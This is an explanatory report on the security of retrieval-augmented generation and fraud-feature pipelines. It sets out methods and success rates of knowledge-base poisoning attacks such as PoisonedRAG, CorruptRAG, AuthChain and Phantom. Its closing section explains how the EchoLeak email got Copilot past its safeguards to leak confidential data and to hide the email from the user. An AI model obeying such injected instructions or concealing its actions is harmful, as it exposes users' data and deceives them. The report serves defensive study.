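# Security of retrieval-augmented generation and live data dependencies in AI systems

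## What does a deployed model depend on besides its weights?

Many AI systems combine a trained model with outside data that the system reads each time it produces an output. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights stay fixed until someone retrains or replaces the model, but the outside data keeps changing. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages in a collection of documents, called the knowledge base, and a language model uses them to answer a question. In fraud detection and similar predictive tasks, software uses live events to compute input values for the model, called features, such as the number of payments a card has made in the last hour. Anyone who can alter, read or cut off this data can influence the system, obtain information from it or stop it without access to the model.

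Facebook's AI research group introduced RAG in 2020 to reduce hallucination (plausible but false answers) and keep a model's knowledge current, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu et al., 2026). A language model on its own cannot give today's stock prices, because its training data ends at some date. With retrieval, the operator can update the documents without changing the model. For predictive systems, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) had already listed data dependencies and changes in the external world among the risks specific to machine learning.

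### From a document to an answer

A hypothetical company sells kitchen appliances and runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant's knowledge base holds product manuals, the returns policy, notes by support staff and posts from the customer forum. A customer asks how long she has to return a blender.

Most of the work happens before the user asks a question. Software collects the documents and splits them into passages, often called chunks, which the system indexes and retrieves as units. Passage size is a compromise because, as Mu and colleagues note, a long passage can obscure its main point and a short one can split an idea. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A vector database stores the embeddings in an index and links each one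 to its passage.

When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers too. The retriever, the component that ranks passages by relevance, compares the question's embedding with those in the index. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question $q$, a passage $p_i$ and an embedding model $E$, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(p_i)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert \, \lVert E(p_i)\rVert}$$

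The retriever sorts the passages by this score and returns the first $k$. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the question's is (0.6, 0.8). A passage from the returns policy at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96, a forum post about returns at (0, 1) scores 0.80, and a passage on cleaning the blades at (1, 0) scores 0.60. With $k = 2$, the retriever returns the policy and the forum post. The score does not depend on a passage's truth, author, or date, so the retriever can return a document planted by an outsider. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that compares the question with a short list of candidates more closely, but it too ranks by relevance.

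A program then pastes the chosen passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes the answer. In the notation of *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025), the retriever maps a question $q$ and a knowledge base $D$ to a small set of documents, $R(q, D) = D_q$, and the generator produces the answer, $y = G(q, D_q)$. The model draws on what it learned in training as well as on the passages, so a wrong passage does not guarantee a wrong answer. But the prompt includes only $k$ passages, so each one included displaces another.

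### From an event to a score

The second invented system scores card payments for fraud. A payment company must approve or refuse each payment within a fraction of a second. Its model reads the amount, the card's number of payments in the last hour, its average payment over the past month, and the travel speed implied by the locations of its last two payments. The model returns a score between 0 and 1, and the company refuses payments that score above 0.9.

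The feature pipeline is the software that computes such features from live data and delivers them to the model. Each attempted payment is an event, and the payment system appends a record of it to an event stream, a running log that other programs read in order. One of those programs updates the card's hourly count and other features and writes them to a feature store, a database built for this purpose. Commercial and open-source feature stores share a two-part design, according to *The Hopsworks Feature Store for Machine Learning* (de la Rúa Martínez, Buso and colleagues), a paper written largely by the vendor of one such store. An offline store keeps the history that developers use to train models, and a fast online store keeps the latest values. When a new payment arrives, the scorer looks up the card's current features in the online store, takes the amount from the payment request, and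 passes everything to the model.

Models often share features. De la Rúa Martínez and colleagues cite a report from Facebook that more than 100 models reused its 100 most popular features. Sharing saves work and brings more scrutiny to each feature, but a single wrong value reaches many models at once.

### Why yesterday's test does not cover today

Both systems have the same form:

$$\text{output} = f(x, D_t)$$

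Here $x$ is the question or the payment, and $D_t$ is the data at time $t$, which means the indexed documents for the assistant and the stored features for the scorer. Everything that stays the same between releases is part of $f$, including the weights, the embedding model, the ranking rule and the code.

When a developer tests the support assistant on Monday, she learns $f(x, D_{\text{Monday}})$ for the questions she tried, but customers on Tuesday receive $f(x, D_{\text{Tuesday}})$. If a colleague uploads a draft policy overnight that shortens the returns period from 30 days to 14, the draft may rank above the current policy in retrieval, and the assistant may give the wrong period even though nobody has changed the code or the weights. A team that reruns its tests only when it releases software would have no reason to rerun them after the upload.

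Monday's test results still apply on Tuesday if the data remains similar in the respects that matter. A fraud model could not work without some such similarity, since nobody can test it on tomorrow's payments. But the similarity is an assumption, and an average can hide its failure. If one answer changes when the developer repeats a test of 1,000 questions, measured accuracy moves by at most a tenth of a percentage point, yet an attacker may care only about that answer. Freezing $D$ at its tested state would keep the deployed data the same as the tested data, but the system would then lack the current information the company built it to use.

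### Integrity, confidentiality, availability and freshness

Information security traditionally protects three properties, for which the Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *CIA Triad* gives the standard definitions. Confidentiality means keeping access and disclosure within authorised limits, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 135 studies, applies these properties to retrieval. An attack on confidentiality infers or extracts protected documents. An attack on integrity makes the system retrieve, produce or act on content the attacker chose, and an attack on availability makes it refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions.

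Besides being intact, secret and available, live data must be fresh, meaning recent enough for the decision that uses it. An outdated returns policy left in the index may be authentic and unaltered, but a model that relies on it will give customers the wrong answer.

For features, freshness has a simple measure. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, defines the served age of a feature as the time between the moment the model reads the value and the latest moment whose events the value reflects. Three delays add up to its upper limit:

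$$\text{age} \le L + W + d$$

$L$ is the time an event takes to reach the pipeline, $W$ is the interval between recomputations, and $d$ is the delay in reading the value. One feature in Rajula's simulation has $L$ = 15 seconds and $W$ = 10 seconds, so its age ranges from 15 to 25 seconds, plus $d$. If the fraud scorer's hourly count had the same timing, it could miss the 15 to 25 most recent attempts by a thief whose script tried one payment a second.

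The limit follows from the definitions and holds only while the pipeline runs on schedule. An early version of Rajula's own test system recomputed a feature only when a new event arrived, so when events stopped, the stored value stayed the same and its age grew without limit. Such a fault can go unnoticed because, according to Rajula, the pipeline still reports success and only the decision is wrong.

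### What five dependencies do to availability

Availability also has a standard measure, the percentage of time a system does its job. *Availability*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), distinguishes hard dependencies, whose failure stops the system, from soft dependencies, whose failure the system can compensate for. If the hard dependencies are independent, their availabilities multiply.

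Suppose the support assistant needs a document store, an embedding service, a vector index, a reranker and a language model, and each is up 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently and the assistant needs all five, its availability is

$$0.999^5 \approx 0.995$$

A service with 99.9% availability is down for about 9 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and the assistant is down for about 44. If it depended on ten such services, the assistant would be down for about 87 hours. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article by Google engineers, puts the usual number of critical dependencies at about five to ten.

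The article also warns that real failures are never wholly independent. This can reduce total downtime when an assistant needs every service to work. If all five services always failed together, for example because they shared a network, the assistant would be down for only about 9 hours. But overlapping failures make backup copies less useful, because a fault that stops the original may also stop the copy.

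Google's engineers therefore require each critical dependency to offer one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it. At 99.99% each, the assistant's five dependencies would cause about 4.4 hours of downtime a year. The other remedy is to turn a hard dependency into a soft one, for example by letting the assistant skip the reranker when it is down and use the retriever's own order. Four hard dependencies would then remain, and at 99.9% each, the expected downtime would fall to about 35 hours a year.

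None of these figures measures whether answers are correct. An assistant that responds promptly all year can have 100% availability even if it is quoting an obsolete policy.

### Who can write to each stage

How exposed a system is depends heavily on who can put data into it. The table sets this out for the two invented systems.

| Stage | Support assistant | Fraud scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Staff, suppliers, anyone with a forum account | Anyone who attempts a payment, and the merchants who send the records |
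| Processing | Engineers who maintain the splitting and embedding software | Engineers who maintain the feature code |
| Storage | The indexing software and database administrators | The feature pipeline and database administrators |
| Lookup | Engineers, and customers through the wording of their questions | Engineers, and payers or merchants through the details of the payment |
| Model | Engineers who write the prompt template, and the model's supplier | The team that trains and installs the model |

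Outsiders can reach a model's input through legitimate access to its data sources. Xu and colleagues note that an attacker does not need to touch the model or the prompt that the user sees.

Systems differ in who can add text to the sources they retrieve from. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the common RAG arrangement as a fixed or specialised collection with known sources and limited write access, and contrasts it with agents that search web pages to which any user can add text. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) assumes a knowledge base with several writers, such as a wiki or a store of user submissions, and points out that a retrieval library like FAISS, which is widely used to search embeddings, does not track who owns a document or restrict who may add one. The company has to add these controls itself. If the appliance maker does not, its index will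 treat a forum post the same way as the official returns policy.

Feature stores look better protected, because De la Rúa Martínez and colleagues report that in practice a single program updates each group of online features. This limits who can write to the store, but the events the program processes still come from outside. A thief who makes several small, ordinary purchases with a stolen card lowers the card's average payment and builds up a normal-looking history, and the pipeline records all of it correctly.

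Read access to the stored documents matters as much for security as write access. Arzanipour and colleagues find the main threat to integrity in the step that embeds and stores documents, and a threat to privacy in the last step, where the answer may repeat retrieved text word for word. A customer without write access can still ask questions that draw out the staff's internal notes.

### Attack and accident

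A failure is an attack if someone causes it on purpose and an accident if nobody intends the harm. The colleague who uploads a draft policy by mistake and the prankster who posts a false returns period on the forum affect the assistant in the same way, because the retriever scores both texts by the same formula. Feature data can also fail on a large scale without an attacker, as it did in the November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare.

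Older security standards already treated accidental and malicious changes to data together. The glossary entry *integrity*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a definition from a Defense Department standard under which data has integrity if it matches its source documents and has not suffered "accidental or malicious alteration or destruction".

Many controls catch both accidental faults and deliberate tampering because they check the state of the data, whatever caused it. Comparing a document with an approved copy reveals a change whether a disk error or an intruder made it. A limit on a feature's age catches a feed that has stopped for any reason. *Managing ML Pipelines* (2021) lists freshness and counts of missing values among the measures that feature stores already keep for ordinary quality control. Hopsworks lets a team define a valid range for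 a feature and check each new value before the store accepts it. Such a check can catch a programming error that turns euros into cents, as well as clumsy tampering.

A careful attacker will choose a value inside the range, so a control that stops nearly all accidental errors may stop very few deliberate attempts. The availability calculation has the same weakness. It multiplies the five figures on the assumption that the services fail independently, but an attacker can pick the service that is easiest to bring down and attack it when the company needs it most.

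## How can planted documents change an answer?

A prankster who posts a false returns period on the appliance maker's forum is trying to poison the support assistant. Poisoning here means planting false or manipulative text in data that a system uses when it answers, without altering the model's training. Most such posts will have no effect, because a post must rank among the first $k$ passages for a customer's question and, if the prompt also contains the official policy, the model must base its answer on the post instead. Since 2024, researchers have worked out how to write text that reliably meets both conditions, at least in laboratory copies of RAG systems.

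### The two conditions a planted text must meet

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defined the problem in the form that most later work uses. The attacker picks some questions and a false answer to each. The attacker can add a few texts to the knowledge base but cannot read its contents, or inspect or query the language model. In the harder, black-box setting, the attacker also has no access to the retriever. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a company uses a publicly available retriever.

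In the notation used earlier for the retriever $R$ and the generator $G$, the attacker looks for a set of planted texts $P$ that solves

$$\max_{P}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\,G(q_i,\,R(q_i,\,D\cup P)) = a_i\,\big]$$

Here $q_i$ is one of $M$ target questions, $a_i$ is the false answer chosen for it, and $D \cup P$ is the knowledge base with the planted texts added. The bracket equals 1 if the system gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted.

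An attacker without access to the model cannot directly solve for the texts that will make it give a false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced this problem with two conditions that each planted text should meet. The retrieval condition requires the text to be among the $k$ passages that the retriever returns for the question. The generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when it reads only that text. A text that produces the false answer on its own is more likely to do so alongside other passages.

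The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would score very high for relevance but contain no answer, so the attack builds each text from two parts. A language model of the attacker's choosing writes the first part, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker tests the passage by giving it to the model along with the question, and asks for a new version if the model does not give the false answer. This took one to three attempts on average. The second part exists only to raise the relevance score. In the black-box setting, it is the question itself, since no other text is closer to the question. In the white-box setting, a program swaps words in this part to bring the text's embedding closer to the question's.

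### What the 97% figure measures

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of questions and documents. One was Natural Questions, a standard benchmark of factual questions, with a knowledge base of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The retriever returned five passages, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. In the black-box setting, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The figure was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and 91% on MS-MARCO, which uses 8.8 million web passages.

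A program counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. This could overcount successes, for example when the model mentioned a claim to reject it, so the researchers also checked the Natural Questions answers by hand. They found a success rate of 98% for PaLM 2 and 92% for GPT-4, compared with the program's 97% for GPT-4.

Simpler attacks show that both conditions matter. When the researchers planted only copies of the question, the retriever returned them every time, but the system gave the false answer to just 3% of the questions. When they planted only the persuasive passages, without the question in front, fewer than half of the retrieved passages were planted, and success on Natural Questions fell to 69%. Success on HotpotQA was 100% because the passages' wording was already close enough to the questions.

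The model read only five retrieved passages, and on average 4.8 of them were planted. The 97% result therefore comes from prompts that contained almost nothing but false text, which makes it less surprising than it sounds for five planted texts in a knowledge base of 2.7 million. This is a fair test of the retrieval step, which let the planted texts take nearly every place, but it provides little evidence of how a model chooses between true and false passages.

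The attack succeeds less often when the prompt also contains true passages. With 50 retrieved passages on HotpotQA, about five of them planted, it succeeded 41% of the time. That is far below 99%, but still high given that about 90% of the passages were clean. The attack was also less successful against an agent, a system in which the model decides what to search for and can search several times. It succeeded on 72% of Natural Questions, 58% of HotpotQA and 52% of MS-MARCO questions.

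### What the attacker must know

Above all, the attacker must know the question. Each planted text in PoisonedRAG targets one question, so an attacker who wants to change the answers to 100 questions must write separate texts for each one.

The exact wording of a question matters less. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question, then tested the new versions on a knowledge base poisoned for the originals. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The attack therefore keeps most of its effect when the attacker can guess what people will ask but not how they will phrase it. An attacker could easily guess that customers will ask the appliance maker about returns, but would find it much harder to anticipate a question about a particular customer's repair.

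The narrow target also makes the attack hard to notice. In the black-box setting, the poisoned Natural Questions system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers changed. A developer who tested the support assistant with random questions would probably miss the attack.

### One text can be enough

Planting five texts for every question takes effort and gives a moderator more to find, but it also gives the attacker a majority. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looked at 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in a system that nobody had attacked. For most of them, fewer than three of the five retrieved passages supported the correct answer, so five planted texts would outnumber the correct passages.

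The same team then limited the attacker to one planted text per question. Under this limit, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 69% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset, depending on the model. The team's own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 85% to 97%. The retriever returned the planted text almost every time for both attacks, so the difference came from the text's content.

A CorruptRAG text presents the correct answer as outdated and the false answer as newer and confirmed. This gives the model an explanation for why the other retrieved passages disagree, and the more of them repeat the correct answer, the better they fit that explanation. The attacker must know the correct answer as well as the question, but can usually look the answer up or ask the system before the attack. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as a coherent piece of false knowledge so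 that it can also affect related questions the attacker did not specify.

This method is hard to defend against because legitimate updates use the same language. When the appliance maker really does change its returns period, it will write in the new policy that the old one no longer applies, and the assistant should follow the new policy. A model that rejected every such passage would resist the attack but give customers outdated answers.

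In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced AuthChain, a different attack that uses a single planted text. They identified three reasons why a lone false document tends to fail: models tend to repeat an answer that several passages share, they rely on what they learned in training, and a text with the question pasted in front reads unnaturally. AuthChain first breaks the question into the thing it asks for, the people or places it names, and the relations between them. One model then writes a passage that covers all of these, while a second checks for gaps and sends it back for revision. Real sources often answer only one part of a complicated question, so a passage that answers all of it has an advantage both in the ranking and in the prompt. Finally, AuthChain adds signs of authority, such as the backing of a suitable institution and a recent date.

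Chang and colleagues tested the signs of authority, such as an institution's name, separately on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without any documents. They gave the models a mixture of correct documents and documents with the answer changed. When half of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer to 17.9% of the questions, and to 55.5% when the false documents carried signs of authority. When three quarters were correct, the figures were 2.5% and 46.1%. Adding correct documents therefore protected GPT-4o much less when the false ones carried signs of authority.

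Across six models, AuthChain's average success was 87% on HotpotQA, 82% on MS-MARCO and 78% on Natural Questions. Comparing these figures with CorruptRAG's is unreliable because the two papers report different success rates for the one attack they both measured. The table gives success rates for GPT-4o with one planted text per question. Both teams used the same retriever and gave the model five passages.

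| Questions | PoisonedRAG, as measured by Zhang and colleagues | PoisonedRAG, as measured by Chang and colleagues | CorruptRAG, two versions | AuthChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52% | 44% | 85–89% | 81% |
| HotpotQA | 67% | 54% | 84–89% | 88% |
| MS-MARCO | 61% | 25% | 85–88% | 84% |

Measurements of the same attack on MS-MARCO differ by 36 percentage points. The choice of questions, the prompt or the wording of the planted texts could each explain part of this difference. A gap of a few points between CorruptRAG and AuthChain therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger. Both papers find that one well-written text can change most answers under these conditions, and that it works much better than a single PoisonedRAG text.

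Related conversation before the target question, which is common in ordinary use, can weaken the attack. When Chang and colleagues added three rounds of it, AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%. They suspect the earlier conversation supplied evidence for the correct answer. They restrict their claims to factual questions and mainly to public knowledge bases such as Wikipedia, and leave open how well the attack would work where someone checks each document before adding it.

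### Texts that wait for a word, or cover a whole topic

An attacker who wants to damage a company's reputation can plant text meant to be retrieved for any question that mentions the company. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack of this kind, which uses one document designed to be retrieved only when a question contains a chosen trigger, such as a brand or a celebrity's name.

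Repeating the trigger many times in the document does not work. In their tests, the retriever never returned such a document. Instead, the attacker takes $n$ unrelated questions $q_j$, makes a copy of each with the trigger $t$ added, and searches for a text $p$ that minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{sim}(p,\,q_j) - \mathrm{sim}(p,\,q_j \oplus t)\Big]$$

$\mathrm{sim}$ is the retriever's similarity score, and $q_j \oplus t$ is the question with the trigger attached. Suppose a text scores 0.3 on average against the plain questions and 0.7 against the copies with the trigger. Then $L$ is −0.4, and the attacker's program keeps replacing words to push $L$ lower. Because the plain questions have little in common, only the trigger can consistently raise the score.

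The attacker no longer has to know the question, but needs a retriever to run this search on. Chaudhari and colleagues used Contriever, a public retriever. With the triggers "Amazon", "LeBron James" and "Xbox", it missed the planted document for 4% to 11% of the questions that contained the trigger. Four small language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then gave the hostile opinion the attacker wanted in 80% to 96% of cases, and never did so without the attack. They tried each trigger on only 25 questions, three times each.

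Phantom's document contains an instruction to the model, while a PoisonedRAG text relies on a false statement. Phantom is therefore also one of the attacks that hide instructions in retrieved text. Two of the four models followed the instruction as written. The other two did so consistently only after the attacker added a string of characters optimised to overcome their safety training. Optimising that string requires access to the model or a similar one.

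The researchers also tried the attack on ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that answers questions about files on a user's own computer. They did not know which retriever it used, so they prepared the document with Contriever. With the application's default collection of gaming texts, the planted document ranked first for a question about the Xbox, and the model wrote the hostile answer. A document prepared for one retriever can therefore work on another in a real product. However, the researchers had put the document on their own machine, and they report examples rather than a success rate. They told NVIDIA about the attack.

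BadRAG, another attack from 2024, also uses triggers. Chang and colleagues describe it as more flexible in the choice of trigger and list privacy breaches and denial of service among its aims. They class both BadRAG and Phantom as white-box attacks and consider such attacks impractical against commercial systems where a large technology company controls the retriever and model. The ChatRTX test suggests that this judgment is slightly too strong for Phantom, at least when the unknown retriever behaves like a public one.

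*FlippedRAG* (2025) describes an attack that works without direct access to the retriever. The attacker examines important queries and their candidate documents, then uses the results to build a substitute that ranks documents much as the hidden retriever does. Text that rises in the substitute's ranking tends to rise in the real one. The attacker aims to change the opinion the system expresses on a controversial subject, and can do so by moving documents with the preferred view up the ranking.

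*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) extends this from single questions to topics, using planted material that aims to shift the answers to many related queries at once, again without access to the system's internals. In the paper's experiments, the attack did better than earlier methods on every measure, and the defences examined were not enough to stop it. Opinion is also harder to monitor than fact. If the support assistant quotes the wrong returns period, a colleague can check the answer against the policy. If it describes one brand of blender slightly less favourably across fifty different questions, each answer may be defensible, and only the pattern would reveal the manipulation.

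### Which parts of a system matter most

These experiments mostly test attacks on one standard arrangement. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 arrangements, combining two collections of questions, three retrievers, three values of $k$, three ways of distributing poison over one or two databases, four ways of splitting documents into passages, and two language models. They then used regression to estimate how much each choice changes the result on average.

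The retriever had the largest effect on whether a planted passage reached the prompt. The baseline was BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. A retriever that follows links between related documents reduced the chance of retrieving a planted passage by 17 percentage points, and one based on embeddings reduced it by 4. The chance was also about 10 points lower on the MS-MARCO document collection than on HotpotQA. Returning five passages instead of two raised it by 9 points.

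The choice of language model had the largest effect on the final answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer about 17 percentage points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout. It also declined to answer less often, which may explain part of the gap. The link-based retriever reduced attack success by 14 points and the embedding-based one by 7.

Pereira and colleagues also tested a rarely studied setting in which the assistant reads from two databases with the same contents. Adding a second, clean database reduced attack success by about 4 points, while poisoning both raised it by about 6. Passage length and overlap made little difference, but they tried only a narrow range, with passages of 512 or 768 tokens (word fragments).

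The ranking of retrievers should be treated with caution because each planted passage in this study opened with the question and repeated its key terms, which strongly favours the attacker when a retriever counts shared words, as BM25 does. BM25's poor results may be due as much to the attack as to BM25 itself. An attacker who expects embeddings can optimise for them, as Phantom does, which might change the ranking. The effects also depend on each other, since the better retrievers helped much more on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA, where planted passages got through under nearly every arrangement once $k$ was large.

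Retrieving more passages (a larger $k$) made PoisonedRAG weaker and this attack stronger because the attacks differ in the number and rank of their planted texts. When five planted texts already hold the first five places, every further passage is clean and dilutes them. When each database has a single planted text and it ranks fourth, the system retrieves it at $k = 5$ but not at $k = 2$. An operator who changes $k$ to weaken one of these attacks may therefore strengthen the other. CorruptRAG seems largely unaffected by $k$, since its success stayed about the same as Zhang and colleagues raised $k$ from 5 to 30.

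### How far does this carry to the open web?

In all of these experiments, the researchers insert the planted text straight into the index, whereas an attacker on the web must first get a search service to collect the page and rank it above competing pages. Zou and colleagues came closest to a public source with a chatbot that read 21 million passages of Wikipedia, where the attack succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions. The chatbot used a copy from December 2018, so no volunteer editor had a chance to remove the false text. They cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, but that estimate comes from research on poisoning training data. An edit that lasts long enough to enter a stored copy may be removed before a system that reads the live page retrieves it.

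The second difference is competition from correct pages. A popular question has thousands of them, and the evidence suggests that this makes planted text less effective. When Zhang and colleagues expanded the correct knowledge available to the model, the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text fell from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions. RAG Security Bench, a benchmark that compares many such attacks, also finds a steep fall when the knowledge base holds many correct texts. But CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time, so having many correct texts does not protect against every attack.

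Planted documents have also changed answers in tests of public AI search products. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had published on his own website an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and had put himself first. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating it. He did not need optimised text or knowledge of any retriever, because he had picked a subject no one else had written about.

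The best-known case with a political motive is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages and in very large volumes. In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and some cited the network's pages. NewsGuard put each claim in a neutral form, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it, so the questions were not a sample of what people normally ask.

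Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the conclusion later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their audit of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, in most cases with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. They attribute the references to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than to successful manipulation of the models. The two audits used different questions, so neither percentage refutes the other. Data voids fit both results, because a search for a false claim that only the Pravda network has covered would find the network's pages.

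A data void and an attack may not be separate explanations, since Germain's test was deliberate and worked because of a void. An attacker who can choose the subject can look for a void, or create one by inventing a name or an event that no honest page mentions. However, the audits cast doubt on the idea that a propagandist can change the answers to well-covered questions through volume alone.

The field tests show that false pages reach the answers of widely used products. They do not measure how many people saw those answers, believed them or acted on them, so the harm remains mostly undocumented. They also do not confirm the laboratory success rates. In the experiments with 80% or 90% success, the researchers controlled the questions, retrievers and insertion methods, and used models released between 2022 and 2025.

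For a private knowledge base, laboratory experiments may be the better guide. The appliance maker's index has no search engine to weigh the reputation of sources, and it has many small data voids, which are narrow topics that few documents cover. If only one document gives the returns period for refurbished blenders, a planted forum post on the subject competes only with that document.

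## What happens when retrieved text contains instructions?

Instead of a false returns period, the prankster's forum post could contain an instruction to the support assistant, such as to add the staff's internal notes to its answer. If the assistant retrieves the post and obeys, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction hidden in content it reads.

The false passages in PoisonedRAG are meant to produce a wrong answer, whereas an injected instruction is usually meant to cause an action or a disclosure. The possible damage therefore depends on what the system can access and do. An assistant that only answers questions can mislead customers or reveal documents. If the company also lets it issue refunds, an instruction in a forum post might trigger one, even if the answer the customer reads is correct.

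A defence against one of these attacks may do nothing against the other. Xu and colleagues point out that detecting injected instructions does not prevent knowledge base poisoning. A passage that merely gives the wrong returns period contains no command to detect.

### Why a prompt has no firm boundary

A RAG system joins the developer's instructions $s$, the question $q$ and the retrieved passages $p_1, \dots, p_k$ into one sequence of text:

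$$c = s \oplus q \oplus p_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus p_k$$

The language model then calculates $P(w \mid c)$, the probability of each possible next token $w$ given the whole sequence $c$. The developer's instructions and the forum post enter this calculation in the same way. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, but the marks are also part of $c$. Training can make a model likely to treat marked text as information rather than instructions, but this can fail.

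Web security practitioners often compare this problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of the database language SQL into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never runs the input as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. In both, a system treats data as an instruction. But a developer who relies on the comparison will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and current language models have none because they only predict the next token. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection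 is.

He prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". His argument is about the model and doesn't settle whether the software around it can limit the harm. It also covers only models that read everything as one sequence, so it might not apply to other kinds.

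The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most people assumed the attacker would be the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), soon after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine. They found that text on a web page could affect the chatbot even when people viewing the page couldn't see it. They compared reading untrusted text to running a stranger's program.

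Greshake and colleagues also described several ways to deliver an instruction. An attacker can put it on a page that ranks well in searches, send it by email, or hide it in text that a user copies and pastes. A short instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They listed possible harms including data theft, fraud, loss of service, and worms that spread when an email assistant forwards the instruction to other people. Their individual demonstrations proved that such attacks were possible on real products, but did not measure how often the attacks would work.

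### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak

The best-documented product case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from Aim Labs' published account.

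The attacker needed only an employee's email address. An ordinary-looking email sent to her from outside the organization became one of the texts Copilot could retrieve, even if she never opened it. When she later asked Copilot a question about her work, it could retrieve the email and place it in the same prompt as confidential files she was allowed to read. The email contained instructions for the model to put the most sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. Her software then tried to load the image, and the request carried the details to the attacker's server.

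The attack had to get past a safeguard at each step. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, but the attacker phrased the email as a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser blocked images from unapproved websites, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. The attacker also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

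In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the discoverers' account, Ravia (2025) calls this technique an "LLM Scope Violation" and warns that other RAG assistants may be vulnerable to it. Text from a stranger directed how the assistant used data that the stranger had no right to see.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything, and disclosed it in June. The repair took nearly five months. According to Kundu's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft reportedly had a fix ready in April but delayed it after its engineers found more flaws in May. An early attempt to block the attack's routes through the affected applications had failed.

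Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to cause "concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. Aim Labs made the attack work on the actual product, but Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Copilot had already had a similar flaw. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 that also started with an email and searched the user's inbox, but the user had to click a link before any data left, a step that EchoLeak removed. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

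### The same weakness in 2026

Researchers disclosed several more flaws of this kind in Microsoft's assistants in 2026. In some, the instructions first arrived in a link that opens the assistant with a question already filled in, rather than in retrieved text.

| Flaw | How the instructions arrived | What the victim had to do | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Email | Ask Copilot a question | Image address that a Teams service fetched |
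| Reprompt, January 2026 | Link, then replies from the attacker's server | Click once | Requests to the attacker's server |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Link | Click once | Image address that Bing fetched |
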